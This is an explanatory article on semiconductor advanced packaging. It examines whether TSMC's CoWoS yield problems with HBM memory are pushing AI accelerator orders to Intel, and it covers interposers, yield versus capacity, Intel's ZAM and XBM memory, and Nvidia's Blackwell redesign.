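# TSMC's HBM packaging problems and the AI chip orders going to Intel

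## What is advanced packaging, and why do AI chips need it?

In August 2026, several industry analysts said that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was having trouble joining AI processors to their memory, and that this gave Intel a chance to win customers. *TSMC's HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say* (Patterson, 2026) reported the claim in the trade publication EE Times.

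A chip factory makes bare rectangles of silicon called dies. Packaging turns a die into a part that can be soldered to a circuit board. The package brings in power, carries signals in and out, and protects the silicon. An ordinary package usually holds one die, while advanced packaging joins several in one unit, with much finer wiring than an ordinary package or circuit board allows. Accelerators, the processors built for AI work, depend on advanced packaging because of the way they use memory.

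### Why the memory sits beside the processor

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the weights of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, at 140 gigabytes. A conversation of 128,000 tokens adds a 43-gigabyte cache, which the processor also rereads for every new token. The processor does little arithmetic on each number it reads, so how fast it can answer depends on the speed of the memory.

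Some division shows how much speed this takes. A standard server memory module, of the type called DDR5, delivers 51 gigabytes a second, according to Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. At that rate one pass through the 140 gigabytes takes nearly three seconds, for a single token. Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 accelerator, reads its memory at up to 22 terabytes a second and needs about 6 milliseconds. It would take some 430 DDR5 modules to match it. (An operator who serves many users at once can share each reading of the weights among them, but every user's cache still needs a reading of its own.)

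Processor speed has also grown faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson note that between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Keeping memory close to the processor also saves energy. According to Patel and Singh, fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an operation on the processor itself takes a few. That is about a thousandfold difference, though the figures come from an older generation of chips. Cerebras and Groq, two makers of AI processors, tried to avoid separate memory chips by filling their processor dies with memory. Language models soon became too large to fit, and both companies had to add external memory.

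### High-bandwidth memory and its wires

Accelerators instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It consists of dies of DRAM, the working memory of any computer, stacked on a base die that manages traffic between the stack and the processor. Thousands of copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, carry power and data up and down the stack.

To build an HBM stack, the memory maker etches holes into a wafer of DRAM, fills them with copper, grinds the wafer thin, adds tiny solder bumps and then stacks the dies. SK hynix, a Korean memory maker, melts all the joints in one heating step and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Samsung and Micron lay a film between the dies and bond them layer by layer under heat and pressure, as Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall*. The newest generation, HBM4, is in production with 12 DRAM dies per stack, and SK hynix is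 qualifying a version with 16. Its stack measures about 13 by 11 millimetres and is 775 micrometres tall, with more than 20,000 vertical connections inside and 16,148 bumps underneath, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip-design conference.

HBM is fast almost entirely because it has so many wires. Ma and Patterson compare a DDR5 module with an HBM4 stack, with every data wire in both running at 6.4 gigabits a second. The module's 64 data wires deliver 51 gigabytes a second, while the stack's 2,048 deliver 1,638. The HBM4 standard allows 8 gigabits a second per wire, which raises the stack's total to about 2 terabytes a second. The previous generation, HBM3E, had 1,024 data wires per stack.

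An ordinary package substrate, the layered board under the chips that carries power and signals between them and the server's circuit board, cannot hold that many wires. Manufacturers build it from copper and insulating film around a core of glass fibre and resin, mostly with wet chemistry, which limits how fine the copper lines can be. An interposer is a thin layer of fine wiring that lies under all the chips in a package and connects them. A bridge is a small piece of silicon that connects two neighbouring chips. *Next Generation Advanced Substrate Technologies for Heterogeneous Integration* (van Eisden, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) gives the line widths in the table below and the bump spacing for the organic interposer. The other two spacings come from *An Open-Source Benchmark Suite of 3D-IC Testcases* (2026), a set of test designs for chip-design software.

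| Wiring under the chips | Width of line / gap (micrometres) | Spacing of bumps (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary organic substrate | 9 / 12 | about 110 |
| Organic interposer | 2 / 2 | 40 to 50 |
| Silicon interposer or bridge | under 1 | about 45 (interposer) |

If the edge of an HBM4 stack that faces the processor is 11 millimetres long, one layer of ordinary substrate has room for about 520 lines along it. That is a quarter of what the data alone requires, and clocks and shielding need more. There is also too little room for the bumps. At a spacing of 110 micrometres, about 11,600 fit on the whole underside of the stack, but SK hynix's part has 16,148.

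Silicon solves this problem because its wires can be thin and closely spaced. *Occamy* (2025) describes a research processor with two stacks of an older HBM generation. Its memory wires are 2.5 micrometres wide, spaced 4.1 micrometres from centre to centre, and less than 5 millimetres long. At that spacing, one layer would fit about 2,700 wires along the same 11-millimetre edge.

A designer can also get around the limit by using fewer wires. JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, has published an HBM variant called SPHBM4, which puts the same DRAM dies on an ordinary organic substrate. To make this possible, JEDEC cut the data signals from 2,048 to 512 and ran each four times as fast. This requires a far more complicated base die and adds some delay. In *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*, Tom's Hardware expects the variant to remain a niche product and the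 leading accelerators to stay with full-width HBM, which requires advanced packaging.

### A finished package, from top to bottom

In Nvidia's Rubin, for example, the top layer holds two large processor dies, eight stacks of HBM4 and smaller dies that handle input and output, all side by side, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Nvidia says the GPU has 336 billion transistors and up to 288 gigabytes of memory, or up to 36 gigabytes per stack. Each stack has 12 DRAM dies and a base die, so the memory alone accounts for 104 pieces of silicon.

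Nvidia uses two processor dies in Rubin because it cannot get a single die twice the size. A lithography machine prints a chip's pattern by shining light through a mask called a reticle. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres (Patel, 2022, *Advanced Packaging Part 2*), and both of Rubin's processor dies are at that limit.

Engineers also use this area, the reticle size, as a unit for measuring packages. TrendForce reports that TSMC plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with around ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks. It would cover about 12,000 square millimetres, the area of a square 11 centimetres on a side. Packages are growing partly because of the memory. The stacks have to touch the processor's edge, and in the usual layout only two of its four edges are free, because the other two carry connections out of the package. Adding memory therefore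 requires more processor edge, unless the stacks grow taller.

The dies sit on a layer of microbumps, solder joints a few tens of micrometres apart, and the fine wiring lies below those. In CoWoS, TSMC's main method of packaging accelerators with HBM, this wiring is an interposer that runs under all the chips. Intel's method, EMIB, sets small silicon bridges into the substrate where two chips meet. TechInsights took apart a B300, an accelerator from the generation before Rubin, for *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* and found its memory on a CoWoS-L interposer, one of TSMC's variants.

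A second, coarser set of solder joints, called C4 bumps, connects the interposer to the package substrate below it. The substrate's wiring spreads out from the narrow spacing of the chips' connections to the wider spacing used on an ordinary circuit board. A last set of contacts connects the substrate to the board, which links the accelerator to the rest of the server.

### Who makes which part

A company such as Nvidia, AMD or Google designs the processor and places the orders, but owns no chip factory. A foundry, usually TSMC, manufactures the processor dies. The memory comes from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron, the only three companies that can make HBM4. Specialist firms make the substrates. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) mentions one of them, Unimicron of Taiwan. Assembly contractors, the best known being ASE and Amkor, package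 and test other companies' chips.

These roles overlap. TSMC makes the base die of SK hynix's HBM4 on a 12-nanometre process, according to DIGITIMES Asia (2026), while Samsung's memory division gets its base dies from Samsung's own foundry. TSMC makes processors and also offers a packaging service, CoWoS.

The industry divides chip production into a front end and a back end. Front-end work is making wafers, round slices of silicon on which a factory prints many dies at once. Back-end work comes next and consists of cutting up the wafers, packaging the dies and testing the result. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a foundry makes an accelerator's processor dies about 16 weeks before the product ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. The HBM has to arrive by then, so a delay in any one part holds up the others.

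One company can make a chip's dies and another can package them. In 2022 Patel counted five firms that did advanced packaging of processors in very high volume: TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also make wafers, and ASE and Amkor, which do not. A designer can therefore have TSMC make its dies and Intel package them, so Intel could gain a packaging order without taking any wafer business from TSMC.

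### Yield and capacity

Packaging yield is the share of packages that work after assembly, assuming the chips that went in worked. Capacity is the amount of work a factory can start in a given time. Analysts measure CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers per month, and each wafer has room for several packages. The output customers receive is capacity multiplied by yield.

A hypothetical packaging line that starts 1,000 packages a week with a 95% yield delivers 950. Eliminating every defect would add only 50 packages a week, while a second identical line would add 950. If the yield were 60%, eliminating every defect would raise output by two-thirds. A company with a high yield and a long queue of customers is therefore short of capacity, and improving its yield will do little to shorten the queue.

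Even a small loss of yield is expensive because a failed package can ruin the good parts inside it. For Rubin, those parts are two processor dies of the largest size anyone can print and eight stacks of scarce memory. *The Future Of Packaging Gets Blurry*, an older SemiAnalysis article, attributes most of the rise in packaging cost to such losses, since the dies keep getting more expensive. SK hynix tests each finished stack before it goes to the packager for the same reason.

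Losses also multiply with the number of steps. If each bond in an HBM stack succeeds 99% of the time, a stack with eight bonds works 92% of the time (0.99⁸). With twelve bonds, the figure is about 89%, though Patel, Xie and Bennett give 87%. They add that real stacks do worse than this calculation suggests, because small misalignments that are harmless in a few layers add up in a tall stack. These losses occur while the memory is being made, before packaging, so packaging yield as defined here doesn't include them.

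Low yield and low capacity also have different remedies. To raise yield, engineers have to find out why packages fail, whether through bending, a bad joint or something else, and change the process or the materials. Adding capacity requires new buildings and machines, which take money and time even if the process works perfectly. Outsiders can easily confuse the two problems because both leave customers with fewer accelerators than they ordered.

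Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. This suggests that packaging and memory, rather than processor fabrication, limited accelerator production. The estimates don't show how much of the packaging limit came from yield and how much from capacity, because Epoch AI had to assume a packaging yield for each accelerator.

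## What did the analysts say in August 2026?

The claim that TSMC has a yield problem in packaging comes from Neil Shah, a co-founder of the market research firm Counterpoint Research. On 17 August 2026, Counterpoint published a short summary of Shah's report on Intel's packaging and memory plans. Shah gave the report itself to Alan Patterson of EE Times, whose article was published by 25 August. Patterson credits the claim to Shah "and other analysts", but the article's opening names only Shah, and the remarks about yield there are his.

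Shah was writing mainly about memory. The public summary, Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), starts from the gap between processor speed and memory speed, and presents three Intel technologies that might narrow it. EMIB, Intel's packaging method, is already in production. Z-angle memory (ZAM) and cross-batch memory (XBM) are new kinds of stacked memory that would replace HBM.

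Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship more than 130 million accelerators with memory in the package over the next five years, for almost $2 trillion in revenue. That averages about 26 million a year, at roughly $15,000 each.

### Four complaints about CoWoS

In the summary, Shah's case against CoWoS is a single sentence listing steep costs, yield risk, limited capacity and high scrap costs. Evidence for one of these complaints does little to support the others.

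The interposer would add to the cost even if the packaging line had no problems, because it has to be larger than any chip in the package and the customer pays for one in every package. Shah also notes that it makes the package thicker.

The complaint about limited capacity also appears in Patterson's article, where Shah calls CoWoS a production bottleneck.

Shah's summary mentions yield risk but contains no measured or estimated figure for how often packages fail at TSMC. TSMC puts its CoWoS yields above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). The overview of Shah's paid report, *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), mentions "defect risk", also without a number.

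Scrap costs depend on the value of the lost parts as well as on the failure rate. If every accelerator in Counterpoint's forecast went through a line with a 98% yield, the line would have to start about 132.7 million packages to deliver 130 million good ones, and would scrap 2.7 million. At $15,000 each, that is about $40 billion over five years, though the real loss would be smaller because the parts cost less to make than a finished accelerator sells for. Still, Shah could be right about scrap costs even if TSMC's yield is excellent.

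The summary is also more favorable to TSMC than the coverage of it, and does not seem to describe a breakdown at the company. Shah writes that TSMC still leads in high-volume manufacturing and in maturity, and that the memory industry's standards tie customers to HBM. Shah calls Intel's proposals only "theoretically attractive" and thinks they will succeed only if Intel delivers on time, solves heat and integration problems, and wins a strong partner, such as Google with the chip designer MediaTek, or a leading memory maker.

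Patterson's article also describes Intel's opportunity too broadly. It says Intel has a chance to win "foundry customers", which normally means companies that buy wafers from Intel, but a company can order packaging from Intel without buying its wafers.

### Z-angle memory

ZAM is a joint project of Intel and Saimemory, a subsidiary that the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank set up in December 2024. It builds on a method of bonding DRAM that Intel developed in a programme for three American nuclear weapons laboratories. According to insideHPC's *Intel and SoftBank Subsidiary Collaborate on Memory for AI and HPC* (2026), Saimemory leads the commercial side, while Intel contributes technology and helps with standards.

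Saimemory's process is new mainly in how it joins the layers of memory. HBM makers put in the vertical connections before they stack the dies. Saimemory bonds whole wafers directly to one another without solder bumps (fusion bonding), leaves only about 3 micrometres of silicon in each layer, and only then makes the vertical connections. A single connection runs through the layers and touches metal rings in each of them. By comparison, each die in a 13-die HBM4 stack 775 micrometres tall has about 60 micrometres, including the gaps.

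Saimemory has built a test stack of this kind, with one logic die and eight DRAM dies. Each DRAM die holds 1.125 gigabytes and has about 13,700 vertical connections, according to figure captions that the VLSI Symposium (2026), a chip-technology conference, released before its June meeting. TrendForce's *PSMC Joins Intel, SAIMEMORY to Demo 9-Layer Via-in-One Architecture* (2026), citing the paper's abstract, reports that the stack worked and passed its reliability tests. Moving one bit of data took less than 0.7 picojoules. Each square millimetre of the stack could carry about 0.25 terabits a second, so a 171-square-millimetre part could carry 5.3 terabytes a second, compared with about 2 terabytes a second for HBM4.

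The test stack is much weaker on capacity. Its eight 1.125-gigabyte dies hold 9 gigabytes in total, a quarter of what one of Rubin's HBM4 stacks can hold. The project aims for two to three times more capacity with half the power consumption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel is co-developing new Z-Angle Memory to compete with HBM*. Saimemory would need many more layers, or much denser ones, to reach that capacity.

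It is less clear how ZAM would eliminate the interposer. Fusion bonding changes the connections inside the stack, whereas an interposer carries the connections between the stack and the processor. A faster stack needs more connections to the processor. At HBM4's speed of 8 gigabits a second per wire, 5.3 terabytes a second would take about 5,300 data wires, compared with HBM4's 2,048.

So the saving has to come from a different link to the processor, and published accounts of that link are vague. In *Intel's ZAM Memory Threatens HBM's AI Throne*, Mujtaba describes a long-term goal of putting the memory, power supply and optical connections on a single substrate, and lists a wireless link that works through magnetic fields. TrendForce cites a Japanese television report of a vertical layout with a wireless connection, which would cut power use by about 40%. The published results from the test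 stack cover bonded layers and wired connections, not a wireless link. Intel could also connect ZAM to the processor through an EMIB bridge, but EMIB can do the same for ordinary HBM, so the removal of the interposer would be due to EMIB rather than ZAM.

Mujtaba writes that ZAM is "approaching completion", but the developers' own schedule is slower. SoftBank (2026) aims for prototypes in the fiscal year ending in March 2028 and commercialization in the fiscal year ending in March 2030, so accelerator designers who need packages in 2026 or 2027 can't use ZAM. Design work was still under way on 22 October, when Saimemory engaged SkyeChip, a Malaysian chip-design company, to provide engineering support and custom circuit designs, according to Design & Reuse's *SAIMEMORY And SkyeChip Collaborate on Next-Generation memory "ZAM" for AI*.

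### Cross-batch memory

XBM is at a much earlier stage. It is known from an Intel patent application filed in December 2024 and made public on 2 July 2026. Unlike ZAM, it changes both the memory cell and the link to the processor.

A DRAM cell stores one bit in a capacitor, with a transistor that controls access to it. Manufacturers normally make that transistor in the silicon at the bottom of the chip. Intel proposes to make it from a thin film in the metal wiring layers above the silicon. Moving the transistor there frees space for more vertical connections and lets the designer divide the memory into many small blocks that work independently. Tom's Hardware's *Intel patent reveals new XBM memory architecture* describes a version in which each die holds about 1.5 gigabytes in 768 blocks. A stack of eight dies would hold 12 gigabytes and a stack of sixteen would hold 24, both less than today's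 largest HBM4 stacks.

XBM's link would make the interposer unnecessary. The base die would gather the data into fewer, faster streams and send them over UCIe, an industry standard for connecting chips within a package, at 32 gigabits a second per wire. That is four times HBM4's speed, so 512 data wires would carry what HBM4 carries on 2,048. Those 512 wires would use nearly all of the roughly 520 lines available along the stack's edge in one layer of ordinary substrate, but a substrate has more than one layer.

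JEDEC's SPHBM4 makes the same trade with ordinary DRAM dies, so avoiding the interposer doesn't depend on XBM's unusual transistors. On 26 August, Nvidia also announced NVHBM, a custom memory that replaces JEDEC's wide link with a narrower, faster one. Shah's firm, Counterpoint Research, reports in a later note, *The $Trillion Bottleneck: NVIDIA's NVHBM and the Fight for the Base Die* (2026), that Amazon's chip division is the first named partner. If using fewer wires does solve the packaging problem, Intel won't be the only company offering that solution.

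The narrow link adds delay because the base die has to pack the data into streams and the processor has to unpack them. Shah lists this delay among the hurdles for Intel's plans.

Intel's application also covers mounting the stack so that the package stays thin, and repairing the stack after assembly. The base die contains spare channels and circuits that can replace faulty parts of the memory. Intel evidently expects defects in a stack this tall, and repair would let it keep some stacks it would otherwise have to scrap.

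Yield risk could return in another form if Intel stacks the memory on top of the processor. Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, has suggested that this could "make a lot of sense" for CPUs. But processors run hot, and TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Hints at Memory Reentry, Eyes CPU-Memory Stacking* (2026) warns that placing DRAM directly on one would cause serious heat and yield problems.

Intel has no XBM product and no published schedule for one, and nobody has shown that this kind of DRAM can be manufactured at scale. TrendForce's *Intel Patent Reveals XBM Matching HBM4 Footprint Without Interposers* (2026) reports that commercialization is expected after 2030. Intel would also need somewhere to make XBM. According to TrendForce's *Intel and Memory* (2026), the company gave up its original DRAM business in 1985 and cancelled Optane, a later type of memory, in 2022. Of the three technologies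 in Shah's report (EMIB, XBM and ZAM), only EMIB can bring in orders in 2026 or 2027.

### How "yield risk" became "yield issues"

Shah's phrase was "yield risk", but the EE Times headline referred to "yield issues", and Patterson opened by describing TSMC's "difficulty" in joining accelerators to HBM. The word "issues" suggests a problem that has already occurred rather than one that may. Patterson quotes Shah's wording two paragraphs later, and the other analysts may have said more about yield. But the opening doesn't mention a failure rate, a failed product or a customer who received fewer chips because of defects.

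Other writers then went further. For example, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's Advanced Packaging Bottleneck* (2026), a newsletter article from 25 August that lists EE Times as its only source, says in its introduction that TSMC is "reportedly facing challenges" that "could delay" shipments. A few paragraphs later, it states without qualification that TSMC "is having yield issues".

The newsletter also says the trouble affects InFO, another of TSMC's packaging methods, as well as CoWoS, and it advises readers to expect constraints or delays for at least 12 to 18 months. Neither Counterpoint's summary nor the opening of Patterson's article mentions InFO, that timeline or the delayed shipments the newsletter describes. The newsletter says Taiwanese media "admit the challenge" and call it temporary, but it does not name or link to any Taiwanese report. Some of this may be true. Supply could well stay tight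 for another year, for instance, but a shortage of capacity would be enough to cause that. The newsletter adds no evidence of a yield problem to what Shah and Patterson had already written, so it is not a second source independent of Shah.

Neither TSMC nor Intel seems to have responded publicly to the EE Times article. A month before it appeared, on TSMC's 16 July earnings call, chairman C.C. Wei said that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, according to TrendForce. Wei also said that Intel's technology "looks good" and that he hoped Intel could scale it up. He had a commercial reason to hope so, because he expects more packaging capacity elsewhere to help TSMC sell more wafers. Wei's remarks support Shah's view on capacity but don't show whether TSMC loses many packages to defects.

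## How does TSMC join HBM to a processor, and where can it go wrong?

CoWoS stands for Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, which is also the order of assembly. TSMC bonds processor dies and HBM stacks to a wafer of interposers, cuts the wafer into modules, and mounts each module on a package substrate. The expensive parts go on about halfway through, so a mistake in any later step can destroy them.

### From blank wafer to finished package

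The original version, CoWoS-S, has a silicon interposer. To make one, TSMC etches narrow holes into a blank silicon wafer, lines them with insulation and fills them with copper (Patel, Xie and Wong, *AI Expansion*, 2023). At this stage, the holes go only partway through the wafer. TSMC then builds layers of copper wiring on top. For each layer, it deposits an insulating film, etches a pattern into it, fills the pattern with copper and polishes the surface flat. The interposer has no transistors, so it is simpler than a processor, but one broken or short-circuited wire can still ruin it.

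Engineers test processor dies before putting them on an interposer, because many don't work. For Nvidia's B200, an accelerator from the Blackwell generation that preceded Rubin, Epoch AI assumes that 40% to 70% of the processor dies are good, with 60% most likely. Each B200 has two of these dies, so at 60%, only 36% of packages would get two good ones without testing (0.6 × 0.6). The industry calls a die that passes the test a "known good die".

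Next, TSMC bonds the processor dies and HBM stacks to the interposer. It coats the interposer with flux, a chemical that cleans metal so that solder will stick to it. A machine places the dies and stacks, an oven melts the solder in all the microbumps at once, and TSMC washes off the leftover flux. A joint fails if the solder doesn't reach its pad, or if it runs into the neighbouring joint and causes a short circuit.

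Such failures often start with warpage, the bending of a part whose materials expand by different amounts when heated. An HBM stack has many thin dies with filler between them, so it bends differently from a solid processor die. If a corner lifts too far while the solder is molten, the bumps under it won't connect.

The joints have to be very reliable because there are so many of them. SK hynix's HBM4 stack has 16,148 bumps underneath, so eight stacks have about 129,000. If every bump were essential, at most one in about 13 million could fail if losses were to stay within 1% of packages. The real requirement is looser, because many bumps carry power in parallel and a package can survive losing a few of them.

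TSMC then fills the gap under the dies with liquid resin, called underfill, and bakes it until it hardens. The resin protects the microbumps from mechanical stress. But trapped air or leftover flux can leave a void, and a bump beside a void has less support. The package may work at first but fail after the chips have heated and cooled many times.

TSMC adds more resin around the dies to hold them in place and polishes the top flat. It then turns the wafer over and grinds the interposer down to about 100 micrometres, roughly as thick as a sheet of paper, until the copper in the holes shows through. The moulded dies are often stiff enough to support the thinned wafer, according to Patel, Xie and Wong. But silicon this thin cracks easily, and all the processors and memory are already attached to it. TSMC adds the coarser C4 solder bumps to the exposed side and saws the wafer into modules. Sawing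 can chip or crack the edges.

Another round of heating joins each module to its substrate. Unequal expansion does the most damage at this step, because silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree Celsius, while a typical organic substrate expands by about 15. The ends of a 58-millimetre interposer are 29 millimetres from its centre. If the silicon and substrate could move separately as they cooled by 200 degrees after soldering, the substrate under each end would shrink about 70 micrometres further than the silicon. C4 bumps may be only 100 to 130 micrometres apart. Because the solder holds the two layers together, the package bends, and the bumps furthest from the centre take the most strain.

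TSMC attaches a metal lid or a stiffening ring to keep the package flat, and the finished package goes through a final test. By then, every heating step since bonding has also heated the solder joints inside the HBM stacks. A stack that was good on arrival can therefore fail the test, and it can't be replaced.

### The thin-interposer crisis with Xilinx

TSMC ran into trouble with thin silicon at the start. Its first CoWoS customer was Xilinx, a maker of FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. Xilinx wanted to place several dies side by side on one interposer so they would work as a single large chip.

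At one point the yield was 0%, Ho (2026) reports in *Behind CoWoS (part 1)*, an interview with former TSMC packaging executive Shin-Puu Jeng. Ho traces the crisis to the thin interposer. TSMC's research from the period included an interposer only 50 micrometres thick, half the thickness that Patel, Xie and Wong give for later production. The 2012 abstract describing it, in *Off-chip Interconnect*, TSMC's collection of abstracts from its papers, lists handling the thin wafer and keeping the package flat as difficulties.

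A second abstract, co-written by Jeng, describes how TSMC reached a high yield on FPGAs on a silicon interposer by managing stress, making the design more robust and changing the manufacturing steps. TSMC (2013) announced in October that all of Xilinx's interposer-based chips of that generation were in volume production. So a very low yield during development is weak evidence of the yield TSMC will reach later, though Xilinx's interposers were far smaller than those in today's accelerators.

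### Why large accelerators moved to CoWoS-L

Silicon interposers become harder to make as they grow. An interposer larger than one reticle needs several masks, whose patterns have to meet exactly at the edges. TSMC calls this stitching. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 conference paper by TSMC engineers Hu, Liang and colleagues, describes interposers of about 2,500 square millimetres stitched from four masks. Using more masks would greatly slow production, and errors at the seams would be hard to control.

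A larger interposer is also more likely to contain a defect. If a wafer has, on average, one fatal defect per 10,000 square millimetres, about 78% of 2,500-square-millimetre interposers would have none, compared with 99% of 100-square-millimetre pieces of silicon. Each bad interposer also wastes more of the wafer. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits only about 20 interposers measuring 43 by 58 millimetres, or about 11 measuring 56 by 80 millimetres.

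TSMC's product page, *CoWoS®*, lists the size limit for CoWoS-S as 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres. TSMC recommends one of the two other versions of CoWoS for anything larger.

| Version | Interposer | Finest line / gap (micrometres) | Volume production since |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One piece of silicon | under 1 | 2012 |
| CoWoS-R | Copper wiring in polymer | 2 / 2 | 2023 |
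| CoWoS-L | Silicon bridges in moulding compound | 0.8 / 0.8 in the bridges | 2024 |

CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. The polymer is flexible, so it absorbs some of the stress between the chips and the substrate and doesn't crack as silicon does. However, the wires in CoWoS-R are coarser, so fewer of them fit between the processor and its memory.

CoWoS-L uses silicon only where it needs the finest wiring. TSMC first forms copper columns on a temporary carrier wafer and places small, tested silicon bridges among them. It fills the gaps with moulding compound, polishes the surface and adds a layer of copper wiring. It then mounts the processor dies and HBM on top, applies underfill and moulding compound, and adds another wiring layer and the C4 bumps underneath. The copper columns provide a direct path from the substrate up to the chips.

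This solves the defect problem because TSMC can throw away a bad bridge without losing a whole interposer. No bridge needs stitching, and the moulding compound absorbs some of the stress. But TSMC has to place each bridge precisely under the edges of two chips. If the bridge is slightly out of position, the fine connections on one side or the other won't line up. The interposer also contains more materials, which expand at different rates when heated.

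Hu and colleagues built a test package with three processor dies, eight HBM stacks and more than ten bridges. They cycled samples 1,500 times between −40 and 125 degrees and found no significant change in electrical resistance. This shows that the joints can last if TSMC makes them well, but the test didn't measure yield.

### Nvidia's Blackwell redesign

Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found two processor dies of nearly full reticle size and eight HBM stacks in one package. In early August 2024, the technology news site The Information reported a design flaw in Blackwell, and other reports said Nvidia's shipments would be late.

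Outside accounts put much of the blame on packaging. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 4 August 2024) cited problems both at TSMC and in Nvidia's design. It described warpage caused by the mix of bridges, dies, interposer and substrate, and stressed how accurately TSMC had to place the bridges between the two processor dies, which exchange 10 terabytes a second. It also reported rumours that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges, as well as the top metal layers and bump layout of the processor die. Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December* also traced the trouble to CoWoS-L and named warpage as a key challenge.

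Nvidia gave a different account on 28 August, when its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had changed the Blackwell GPU mask to improve production yield. When an analyst asked about packaging problems, chief executive Jensen Huang replied that the mask change was complete and that no functional changes had been necessary. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4* reports both statements, along with a $908 million write-down that quarter, mainly for failed Blackwell parts.

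In October Huang said that the chip worked but a design flaw had made the yield low, and that this was "100% Nvidia's fault" (Reuters, quoted in TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault*). According to Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang*, the flaw was in the processor die and TSMC discovered it late in production. PC Gamer reports that TSMC also helped to fix it.

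Both accounts can be right. GPU masks print the layers of the processor die, including the top metal layers and bump sites, which meet the package. A die can therefore work on its own and still fail too often once TSMC bonds it to an interposer. This would explain why Huang called the chip functional while people close to the packaging line saw a CoWoS-L problem, but it is an inference, since Nvidia's announcement didn't say which layers had changed.

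The evidence points to Nvidia's chip design as the main fault. Nvidia told investors that it had changed the GPU mask to raise the yield, so at least part of the fix was in the die. Huang had a reason to protect TSMC, because Nvidia depends on it, and his "100%" may be too generous. CoWoS-L was new, and a more forgiving process might have tolerated the flaw. But nothing Nvidia or TSMC has said supports putting most of the blame on TSMC. A chip design with a flaw like Blackwell's could also cause low packaging yields at another packager, such as Intel.

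Blackwell is also an early example of yield and capacity problems occurring together. In the same article, Patel, Chu and Nishball report that, even apart from the yield problem, TSMC didn't have enough CoWoS-L capacity. It was building one factory for CoWoS-L and converting CoWoS-S lines in another. As a stopgap, Nvidia planned a smaller accelerator with a single processor die and four HBM stacks, which TSMC could package with CoWoS-S.

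Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the mask change resolved the yield problem by late 2024. Epoch AI still assumes a lower yield for CoWoS-L than for CoWoS-S (95% to 99%), because CoWoS-L is newer and more complex.

### What HBM4 and larger packages make harder

HBM4 makes the interposer more complicated. It doubles the data wires and needs additional power supplies, which take up room that signals could have used. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports on this year's ECTC, the main packaging conference, where Samsung estimated that HBM4E, the faster successor to HBM4, could need twice as many interposer layers as HBM3E and five times as many as HBM2. Samsung proposed a design with eight layers, a fifth fewer than it would otherwise expect to need. Each layer requires another round of depositing,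 etching, filling and polishing, which can introduce defects.

Samsung also expects HBM4E to consume 86% more power than HBM3E. Heat is still manageable in stacks of 16 DRAM dies, but Samsung thinks stacks of 20 or 24 will need new methods. One option is to bond copper directly to copper inside the stack, without solder. In Samsung's comparison, this lowered the memory's internal resistance to heat flow by about 12%. It would help the accelerator run cooler, but wouldn't by itself make the stack easier to attach to an interposer.

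Designers also want bumps closer together to fit more connections into the same area. Below a spacing of about 25 micrometres, each bump contains so little solder that missed connections and short circuits become much more likely. Ahmad and colleagues make this point about Intel's EMIB-T, but TSMC's microbumps are also solder joints.

At the same conference, the chip-design company Marvell presented a custom HBM that, like SPHBM4, uses fewer, faster wires. It has 1,024 data channels instead of 2,048. The longest wires on the interposer shrank from 6.5 to 1.5 millimetres, and Marvell could use an organic interposer with lines 2 micrometres wide.

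Larger packages cause the most trouble when TSMC mounts them on the substrate. In 2023, *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, by another group of TSMC engineers (Hou, Lee and colleagues), warned that this step would become the bottleneck when interposers reached five to six reticles, or 75 to 85 millimetres long. The ends of a longer interposer are further from its centre, so they move more as the package heats and cools. Flux is also harder to wash out from under it, and the finished package may be too warped to solder onto a circuit board.

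To solve this, they added six more wiring layers under the interposer and extended them across the whole substrate. These layers absorb stress and widen the spacing between connections to 400–500 micrometres, which makes the final soldering much easier. They built a sample 91 millimetres square with six processor dies and twelve HBM stacks. With a stiffening ring, it bent by less than 200 micrometres at room temperature and less than 120 at 240 degrees. They tested only a few samples, and only for mechanical strength.

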